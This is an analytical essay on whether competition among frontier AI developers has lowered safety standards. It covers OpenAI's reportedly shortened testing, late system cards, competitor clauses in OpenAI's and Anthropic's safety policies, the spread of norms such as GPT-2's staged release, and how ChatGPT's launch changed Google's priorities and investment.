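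It is also doubtful that every model understood the game. The researchers checked this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of a race only 37% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Larger models may do better. Even so, the study is evidence about how particular models respond to particular prompts, and it reveals almost nothing about how the companies that built them behave.

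### Rushed protein structures

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biologists, whose careers depend on being first. They work out the three-dimensional shape of proteins, usually by firing X-rays at protein crystals. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Taking longer can produce a better structure, but it raises the risk that another team will publish first.

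Structural biology has objective measures of careful work, which AI research lacks. Scientists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which calculates or checks several measures of quality. These include how fine the detail is and how well the proposed structure fits data that the team set aside for testing. Scientists cannot easily manipulate these scores.

Hill and Stein examined 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein. They predicted how often other researchers would cite each structure, using facts that scientists would have known in advance, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. Compared with teams working on structures at the 10th percentile of predicted citations, teams working on those at the 90th percentile were about 60% more likely to be racing a rival, finished about two and a half months sooner,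 and produced structures whose quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Promising proteins might be harder to work on, which would lower quality without any rushing. Hill and Stein first controlled for the size of each protein, which changed the results little. They then looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to map many different proteins and care less about being first. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories.

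When a protein was more promising, quality fell less among these groups than among ordinary laboratories. If difficulty explained the whole decline, quality should have fallen equally in both. The extra fall among ordinary laboratories is therefore a better estimate of the effect of competition.

| Promising structures compared with less promising ones | Ordinary laboratories | Part that Hill and Stein attribute to competition |
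|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | About 2.5 months shorter | More than 4 months shorter |
| Quality | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 0.4 standard deviations lower |

The effect on time is larger in the second column because the structural-genomics groups spent longer on promising proteins, while ordinary laboratories spent less. Hill and Stein trust the time estimates less than the quality estimates because the archive does not record the months a team spends growing crystals.

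Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with scientists from several fields. When they described a project as very competitive, researchers expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. This supports the idea that rushing is the cause, though it relies on what people say they would do.

The study is better evidence than the laboratory game that competition can make skilled people less careful, but applying it to AI takes some caution. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same protein structures again, at an estimated cost of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. An AI company can also fix some faults after a release, but it can't undo harm the model has already done. On the other hand, a biologist who comes second loses most of the credit, while a company that releases a similar model a month later can still sell it.

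Another result in the study shows why time can be a misleading measure of care. On average, structural-genomics groups finished more than a year sooner than ordinary laboratories, partly because they rarely wrote a paper. Their structures scored slightly better, though they also tended to be simpler. A short project can still be careful, because some of the months in a longer one can go to work that doesn't affect quality.

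### How long OpenAI tested its models

Most claims that AI companies have lowered their safety standards concern testing time, and OpenAI is the usual example. Those claims start with the six months OpenAI waited before releasing GPT-4, only part of which it spent testing.

OpenAI's safety team reportedly had little time to test GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, the company sent out invitations to a launch party before the team had run its tests. "We basically failed at the process," a source said. If this is accurate, the order of events is more damaging than the length of the test period, because tests can only inform a release decision if the company is willing to postpone the launch when the results are bad.

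On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said testing had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources.

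City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week, and that some researchers at OpenAI said it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. One current tester called the approach reckless.

These accounts come from people close to the work, and eight of them are harder to dismiss than one. But the sources were anonymous, and people unhappy with a company are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. They may also have seen only part of the process. An outside tester with four days to examine a model may not know what OpenAI's own staff did in the previous two months.

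OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development security tests come under pressure*. The efficiency argument is reasonable for tests with fixed questions. If a company has 5,000 questions about dangerous chemistry and a reliable way to grade the answers, it can use software to run the whole test in an afternoon, where people might need weeks. It can then repeat the test on the next model with almost no extra work.

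Automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing, according to a person familiar with the process whose account Windows Central relayed. A standard set of questions might have revealed them sooner, but only if somebody had already known what to ask. More capable models can do more things, so the work of looking for unknown dangers probably grows with each generation, even as routine tests get faster.

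OpenAI often tested checkpoints and then trained the model further before release, which saves time because testing and training can overlap. According to The Decoder, a former technical employee called this bad practice, since the public receives a model that the testers never examined. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may well be true, and the company could support the claim by running the automated tests on both versions and publishing both sets of results.

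Another complaint was about tests in which testers fine-tune a model on specialist material, such as biology papers, and then measure how dangerous it has become. The aim is to find out what a determined criminal could achieve. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a model from early 2025, gave such a result for the older GPT-4o but none for the company's newer models. No industry standard required the test. Its absence is still more informative than the number of days spent on testing, because faster software cannot make up for a test that a company doesn't run.

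### Late and missing system cards

Outsiders learn about most of these tests from system cards, and in 2025 companies released several important models without one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March as an experimental model and published a card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August.

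These cases show a decline in disclosure, but not necessarily in testing. Google may have finished its tests before March and been slow to write them up. Still, when a model card appears three weeks late, customers can't use it to decide whether to use the model in those weeks, and outside researchers can't use it to raise objections before the launch. Labels such as "experimental" also made it easier for a company to release a model widely without treating it as a full release.

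Competition is a plausible reason for holding back a model card, but a weaker one than for cutting back on testing, because writing a card takes far less time than examining a model and skipping it saves little. A company might also hold a card back to hide weak results, to keep technical details from rivals, or because its staff have moved on to the next launch.

Outsiders could not learn much more from OpenAI's internal rules. When the newsletter Obsolete asked the company about the reported cuts in testing, a spokesperson pointed to its updated safety framework. A former employee told the newsletter that details of safety procedures were so closely held inside OpenAI that it was hard to know what the company had promised or whether it had kept its promises.

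### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on which safeguards each level of dangerous capability requires, contains more direct evidence about competition than the testing times do. A clause added in April 2025 allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has really changed. It must also judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

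The clause is based on marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm but still inconvenience its customers. But a second unprotected model may add considerable risk, because it could reach more people, be easier to use or be better at a particular dangerous task. OpenAI itself decides whether the added risk is meaningful.

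The requirement to remain stricter than the rival limits how far standards can fall. Suppose two developers both adopt such a clause and start with equally strong safeguards. Neither can invoke it in response to the other, because neither has released an unprotected system. If a third developer with no such policy releases one, the clause allows both to lower their safeguards to just above that developer's level. It would therefore let the least careful company influence the standards of the others, although it would not start a decline by itself.

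In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped a pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The pledge had been part of earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
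| What matters about the rival | It has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It is close behind or ahead |
| What the developer may do | Require weaker safeguards | Continue development instead of pausing |
| A careful rival | Gives no reason to use the clause | Can still be a reason not to pause |

OpenAI's clause depends on a rival's carelessness, whereas Anthropic's change depends on a rival's position, so even a very careful competitor could be a reason to keep going. This resembles the rule in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one company might do little good if a less careful one then takes the lead. But every company in a close race can make the same argument, including all those that consider themselves the careful one.

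The two policies are unusually good evidence that competition influences safety policy, because the companies themselves link their safeguards to competition. They are weaker evidence that standards have fallen in practice. A clause that permits OpenAI to reduce its safeguards does not show that it has done so, and Anthropic may never face the situation in which it would once have paused. But outsiders can no longer count on either company to hold to its standards whatever its rivals do.

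### Standards that have risen

Over the same years, developers became stricter in other ways. Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models, published in May 2025, ran to 120 pages, about twice the length of GPT-4's. In late 2024, British and American government institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the pledge to pause, also required the company to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

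Length is an imperfect guide because a card can have many pages on tests that are easy to run and little on the most dangerous uses. But a longer card at least gives outside researchers more claims to check, and several tests in recent cards, such as those for whether a model deceives its developers, had no real equivalent in early 2023.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could see how long tests take, which ones the company skips and whether managers set a launch date before the results arrive. A published system card shows none of this. The value of the promise will depend on what the evaluators may see and whether they can publish it. OpenAI's pledge to match a rival's stricter practice also differs from what the race models mostly predict, which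 is that companies will match each other's carelessness.

Laws have replaced some of the voluntary promises. In April 2025, City AM reported that Britain and the United States had no binding rules of this kind and that the European Union's were about to arrive. Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since January 2026, a Californian law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report on their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

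SB 53 makes it harder for companies to release new models without model cards, as happened in 2025. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, so a company cannot exempt a large new model by calling it experimental. The law does less to limit the competitor clauses, because it requires a developer to follow its own framework, and a developer that lowers its safeguards under an exception in that framework is still following it.

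The record for 2026 is mixed. Anthropic gave up its strongest promise, but both it and OpenAI interrupted some of their work that year because of safety problems, which they would not have done if they had simply put speed first.

### Was competition the cause?

Shorter testing times alone don't show that competition lowered standards. There must also be evidence that the tests became worse and that competition was the reason. Testing time depends on how many tests a company runs, how fast it can run them and how many people work on them. If software makes testing ten times as fast, a company can run twice as many tests in a fifth of the time. If the company also drops the slow tests that need experts, the number of tests can rise while the most important dangers get less attention.

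Testing times are also hard to compare because the models differ. GPT-4 was a new generation with many unknown abilities, so months of exploration made sense. A minor update to a model the company has already studied needs less. A fair comparison would require two models that differ equally from their predecessors, and evidence of whether the later one faced the same tests with the same amount of expert time. The reports about OpenAI do not allow this comparison, although the claim that resources fell along with time makes efficiency a less convincing explanation for the shorter testing.

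Even a real decline in testing could have causes other than competition. GPT-4 reached the public without a catastrophe, and managers may have concluded that so much testing was unnecessary. Safety staff may have left. A company without rivals would also want to sell a finished model sooner, because an unreleased one earns nothing. Anyone who blames competition has to show that OpenAI would have tested more if Google and the others had been further behind.

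Some circumstantial evidence suggests that competition has lowered safety standards. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference began. If OpenAI chose that date to get ahead of Google, and its safety team had to fit its work into the remaining time, then competition shortened the tests. But companies also choose launch dates for publicity, and a test team can be short of time before any deadline.

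Hill and Stein could separate competition from other causes because they had a common measure of quality and groups that did the same work without the same need to be first. Frontier AI has no such comparison group, and each developer chooses and reports its own tests. A weaker version of their method might still work within one company. Researchers could compare launches just before a rival's expected release with launches at quieter times, and check whether the company skipped more of its planned tests when a rival's release was near. They would need the original test plans and the dates on which testers got access, which embedded evaluators could collect.

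A company can do more safety testing than it did in 2023 and still do too little, because a model that can break into computer networks needs much more testing than GPT-4 did. Competition may have its largest effect by slowing the growth of precautions while models become more dangerous. A list of past testing times would not reveal this effect, because it would show an improvement every year.

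## Do norms spread from one developer to another?

AI developers copy one another's conduct, most readily when they give up little by doing so. OpenAI feared in 2023 that racing would spread bad norms, while Anthropic hoped that good ones would spread too. Similar behavior at two companies doesn't prove that one copied the other, because both may be responding to the same customers and laws.

### How a practice travels

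A company may copy a rival's practice because it has worked, or because not having it has begun to look bad. Recruits and customers add to the pressure, since a company that loses an engineer or a contract over a missing safeguard has a commercial reason to add it.

Staff also take practices with them when they change jobs. In 2019 Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued publicly for releasing the language model GPT-2 in stages. He co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and in April 2026 Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* traces this connection, although Anthropic might have made the same decision without him. Departures can also weaken a developer's practices. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, including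 Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems.

A leading company's conduct can set a standard for its rivals or give them an excuse to do less. If the leader tests each model for six weeks, a rival that tests for two has to explain why, but it no longer has to if the leader also cuts its testing to two weeks. OpenAI's safety framework includes a version of this excuse in its clause about rivals with weaker safeguards. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

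Companies can also copy the appearance of a practice without adopting it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily a company can signal good conduct it doesn't practice. A published safety policy is fairly easy to fake because outsiders see the document but not the tests behind it.

### GPT-2, released in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size). It released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

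OpenAI waited because it was worried about misuse, such as fake news and impersonation, not about racing. It left about three months between releases and used the time to study each version before releasing a larger one. For example, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the versions. The average scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that the small final increase had made it more inclined to publish the full model.

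Within months, other developers followed OpenAI in withholding large language models. Hugging Face, a company that develops language software, decided not to release a large GPT-2 model. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington withheld the larger versions of Grover, their own text generator, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, from August 2019, concluded that coordination is "difficult, but possible". By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had publicly released a full-size model.

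Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish his replication but changed his mind after talking to researchers. The restraint did not last much longer, as students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. A single release makes a model available to everyone, so a norm of withholding works only if almost every developer follows it. If five groups each have an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do so is 59%.

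By November, other developers had released larger models than GPT-2. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release, and reported no strong evidence of misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, concluded that keeping the model secret was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could replicate it. They also found that online discussion of misusing GPT-2 had declined by mid-May. They believed that media coverage of the original announcement had prompted the discussion, suggesting that calling a model too dangerous to publish can itself draw interest in misusing it.

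This is the clearest case of developers copying a delay, but the evidence comes from OpenAI's own account, and most of the imitators were research groups or small companies with little revenue at stake. The delay also did not stop other developers from training similar models. The chip company NVIDIA trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the original, before OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2.

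Later developers had mixed success with releasing models in stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's own servers in 2022, and that somebody leaked the model's weights (the values of its parameters) 12 days later. By 2026, staged release had survived mainly as limited access to a single model. *The Deferral Trap* reports that when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it published a 244-page system card and gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defenses first.

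### The missing details of GPT-4

OpenAI published the size of every GPT-2 model and eventually released all their weights. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither, citing competition and safety. OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

OpenAI was probably not the only cause of the secrecy that followed. Six days before GPT-4's launch, Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. Any developer with valuable methods also has a commercial reason to hide them, so secrecy can become normal without imitation. OpenAI's report may still have made secrecy more respectable, since a rival could now point out that the market leader disclosed no more.

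Companies today disclose only a little more about how they make their models. OpenAI described GPT-4's data as a mix of public material, such as internet text, and material licensed from other companies. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* credited Anthropic with disclosing how it acquired the data for its Claude 4 models. Anthropic's disclosure included more categories, such as data from consenting users and paid contractors, and described how the company's web crawler worked, but much of it was still a list of general kinds of data.

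The GPT-4 report may also have helped spread a better norm. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits it with setting a precedent for publishing test results, safety disclosures and a model's limitations together, which influenced the rest of the industry. A developer can follow both norms, because disclosing a model's faults helps rivals less than disclosing how to build it.

Secrecy limits the value of these disclosures. In 2026, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results for two newer Anthropic models. Some depended on internal testing software or on more computing power than most outsiders can afford. Simula noted that similar practices were common across the industry.

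### Safety frameworks after September 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had introduced the general idea of such frameworks earlier that year.

Anthropic published a safety policy for its frontier models in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to evaluate their models for severe risks and take the necessary precautions. Only those three had already released detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies joined the commitments later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a safety policy.

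The later frameworks left out more of the demanding parts. The table separates the first three companies from the nine that followed, using the lists in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| Element of the framework, December 2025 | First three companies | Nine later companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 3 | 9 |
| Oversight of how the company follows its policy | 3 | 9 |
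| Protection against theft of the model | 3 | 8 |
| Capability thresholds | 3 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 3 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 3 | 5 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 3 | 4 |

Every company promised some safeguards and some oversight, but only five of the nine later companies said when they would stop developing a model. The count doesn't measure how strict each promise is, so it may make the frameworks look more alike than they are.

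OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks before the summit, so imitation is a plausible explanation for theirs. The other companies had a more direct reason, because they had promised governments that they would act. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still lists six signatories without a framework, including the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and Minimax.

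Anthropic (2026) reviewed the results when it rewrote its policy that February. It took some credit for the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and said that some companies had adopted filters against bioweapons requests similar to its own. It also said that the principles behind such voluntary policies had informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic had also hoped to persuade other companies and governments to act when a model crossed a danger threshold, and it mostly failed. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed one, so its argument to outsiders was weak.

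By 2026, frameworks were widespread and partly required by law, but the company that published the first one had withdrawn its strictest promise. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic supporter of the change pointed out that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Discussing the post on LessWrong, an internet forum, one commenter said that the case for such policies had always depended heavily on turning them into regulation.

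When a standard spreads, its faults can spread too. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic's policy focused from the start too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing products. If she is right, companies that copied the policy closely may have copied that imbalance.

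### What a delay tells rivals

Any company can say that it cares about safety. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner discuss how to make such claims believable in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They define a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if it backs down or breaks its word.

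They distinguish signals by when and how the sender pays:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model.
- **Sunk costs** are part of the commitment from the start, as when a company builds a testing facility.
- **Installment costs** fall due in the future, as with continuing inspections.
- **Reducible costs** come at the start, but the sender can recover them over time. Investment in models that are easier to understand is an example.

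A delay is convincing evidence that a company is careful only if a careless company would not find it worthwhile. Suppose that waiting costs $100 million in sales and earns a reputation for caution worth $60 million (both figures are invented). A company interested only in profit will release its model. A company that would also give up $50 million to avoid provoking a rush among its rivals will wait, because the two benefits total $110 million, so observers can tell the companies apart. If the reputation were worth $120 million, both companies would wait, and observers could not infer their motives from the delay.

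The brief's example is Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic trained the first version in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Imbrie and colleagues class the lost revenue as an installment cost, and praise Anthropic for avoiding the kind of corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release appeared to provoke. Toner was on OpenAI's board when the brief came out, so her praise for a competitor is more notable.

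Anthropic has not quantified what it gave up. With hindsight, the largest loss was probably the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, which OpenAI did with ChatGPT in November 2022. But a signal's strength depends on how much the sender expects to lose by sending it, and few people in the summer of 2022 foresaw how popular chatbots would become.

No rival is known to have delayed a model in response to Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude. OpenAI launched ChatGPT while Claude was still unreleased, and Anthropic didn't explain its decision publicly until 8 March 2023, when its own delay was ending. OpenAI had been holding back GPT-4 since August 2022, so it was not responding to that explanation. Claude may have influenced the race despite being kept secret. One forum commenter guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT partly because someone there had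 seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic meant to send a signal. It said it wanted to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities, which would be a reason to wait even if nobody noticed. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* itself cautions that not all signals are intentional and that companies may assess costs differently from governments.

A signal that depends on a developer keeping up a commitment over time, known as an installment cost, stops being informative when the developer abandons the commitment. Anthropic later released models that it described as advancing the frontier, such as Claude 3 Opus in 2024. In 2023, a commenter on *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* had already worried that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up progress by racing each other.

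Toner has since described a different norm. After OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Axios reported her argument that pacing AI development means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. This is a better goal than a set number of months, but rivals would find it harder to check, because only people with access to a company's tests can judge whether it waited long enough.

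### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can raise safety standards as well as lower them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt published safety techniques and match responsible practices that attract good staff. He says the phrase does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He adds that detailed public analyses of risk would help society oversee the industry.

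Amodei's evidence comes from hiring. Many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is believable because AI companies compete hard for researchers, but he doesn't name the practices or the companies, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it.

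Amodei admits that although a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He maintains that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in front, and that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz objects on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think better practices make up for the extra speed. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company could set an example from second place. Finally, he worries that job candidates may praise a practice to show Anthropic that they fit in, which would mislead other companies about how much it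 matters to recruits.

The disagreement depends partly on what rivals would have done without Anthropic. If they would have advanced almost as fast, Anthropic has added some safety without bringing dangerous AI much closer. But if its models have brought dangerous AI a year closer, the practices it spread would have to be worth more than an additional year of safety research and lawmaking. Neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz measures the acceleration.

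The histories of GPT-2, GPT-4 and the safety frameworks support a modest version of Amodei's claim. Competitors will adopt a precaution that has little effect on their products and launch dates, and a law can then make it harder to abandon. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI quickly promised to match Anthropic's commitment on independent evaluators. But Mowshowitz reports that both companies have let evaluators in without granting the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

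The evidence that bad norms spread by imitation is weaker, because secrecy benefits a developer whether or not its rivals are secretive. The evidence that delays spread is weaker still. The laboratories that followed OpenAI's example in 2019 had little to sell, and neither the delay of GPT-2 nor that of the first Claude led a major competitor to hold back a commercial product.

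## Does releasing a model bring more advanced AI sooner?

A new model can speed up AI development in several ways, some of which work just as well before the model is publicly released. Delaying the release interrupts only the ones that depend on it.

| Channel | How it could speed up the field | Does it need a public release? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that something works | Rivals stop doubting an approach or a product and copy it | Not for technical proof, since a paper or private demonstration can be enough; proof of mass demand does |
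| Investment and demand | Investors and customers put more money into AI | Partly, since investors can see a model privately but most customers can't |
| Rivals' change of priorities | Other companies move staff and chips to competing models | Usually, because a popular product creates the pressure |
| Leakage of methods | Rivals learn how the developer built the model, or train on its answers | Not for methods, which staff take with them when they change jobs; training on answers needs access to the model |
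| Revenue and user data | The developer can pay for its next model and improve it | Mostly, though partners and testers supply a little of both |
| Use in AI research | The model helps researchers build its successors | Not for the developer's own staff; outside researchers need access |

These channels can help followers catch up with the leader, or help the leader reach the next level of capability sooner. Catching up does not directly shorten AI timelines, but it reduces the lead, and in *Racing to the Precipice* a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions.

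### What rivals learn from a release

Google probably learned little about the technology from ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022. Nico Grant and Cade Metz of the New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could rival ChatGPT. Google's researchers had also developed the core technology behind ChatGPT. But Google had not tested whether the public would embrace a chatbot that still made things up. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said that when ChatGPT came out he knew "the window had shifted", according to NDTV.

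How a model is released can matter as much as when. A few days before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI had given programmers access to a closely related model, text-davinci-003. Paul Christiano, who had led research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, discussed the difference in early 2023 under his forum post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought ChatGPT had such a large effect because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with users, anyone could try it, and most people had not noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. This fits OpenAI's remark in the GPT-4 system card that quiet communication has limits.

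Rivals can also train on a released model's answers, a technique called distillation. They send the model thousands of requests, keep the best answers, and fine-tune their own model to produce similar ones. In March 2023, Stanford University researchers used 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model to train a small model called Alpaca for less than $600. Distillation mainly helps developers who are behind, because the training examples are only as good as the model that wrote them. A developer can limit distillation by restricting access to its model, but any customer who can send enough requests could pass the answers on to a rival.

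The methods behind a model are hard to learn from its answers. OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing how it had trained the model, so the launch revealed less than a full technical paper would have. But delaying a release doesn't stop people who know the methods from taking them to another company. By December 2025, according to Fortune (2025), dozens of top researchers had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, and for a new AI laboratory at Meta.

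### How Google responded to ChatGPT

Google's response is the clearest case of a release changing a rival's priorities. Its managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) described a massive expansion of Google's efforts to catch up with OpenAI. Grant and Metz, who had obtained an internal memo and audio recording, reported that Pichai had upended the work of many groups. Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products before a conference in May 2023.

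This is good evidence because people inside Google identified ChatGPT as the cause at the time. It is also relevant to OpenAI's worry about standards, since some of the reassigned staff had worked on safety. They may have worked on making the new products safer, so the transfer alone does not show that Google became less careful.

Pichai has since said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "a few months down the line". He said the chatbot still had many problems and that releasing it at that point would have been very risky. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023.

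His account may understate the effect. A chief executive would rather be known for holding a product back than for missing an opportunity, and The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) presents his remarks as a reply to people who say Google missed the moment. Google also had a commercial reason to wait, because advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue and people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advertisement. Without a competitor, Google might have waited much longer than a few months.

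In either case, Google released a chatbot sooner, but releasing LaMDA did not make it more capable. ChatGPT brought advanced AI closer only to the extent that Google and others then put more people and computing power into the next generation of models. They probably did, but the reports from that winter do not include amounts.

Three years later, the positions were reversed. In December 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a code red because Google's Gemini was gaining ground. According to Fortune, he promised in a memo that OpenAI would release a new model the following week, and said it had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. Gemini 3 had come out only weeks earlier, so OpenAI had presumably trained most of the new model already. Google's release may have led OpenAI to launch the model sooner and changed what its staff worked on next, but it can't have made that model much more capable.

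### Where the money came from

Private investment in generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) reached about $25 billion in 2023, roughly eight times the 2022 total, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Observers at the time gave ChatGPT much of the credit. Prakash (2023), in *Google’s Cloud CEO hits back at A.I. competitors*, wrote that ChatGPT had started an arms race among the largest technology companies. The article noted that Microsoft had put billions into OpenAI and planned to build OpenAI's technology into the Bing search engine.

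However, the AI Index also found that total private investment in AI fell in 2023, so some of the $25 billion was probably money that investors would otherwise have put into other kinds of AI. That shift could still have brought more advanced AI sooner if language models were the quickest route to it. Other products were also attracting investors before ChatGPT. By the end of 2022, more than 3 million people had used DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator.

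It is hard to say how much progress the extra money bought. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint) reports a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Some participants estimated how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of a given input. They thought halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most and halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms least, with funding and training data in between. They thought every input had contributed substantially. But so many answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question.

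By 2026, spending was far larger. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarizes an international panel's finding that investment in AI infrastructure was unprecedented in scale and speed, and was propping up parts of the American economy. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for the year, not all of it for AI, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times.

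A single launch probably attracts less new investment today than ChatGPT did. Investors learned from ChatGPT in 2022 that chatbots could be a mass product. By 2026, they had already paid for data centers on the assumption that better models would keep coming, so a disappointing launch, or a long gap between launches, might now affect investment more than another success.

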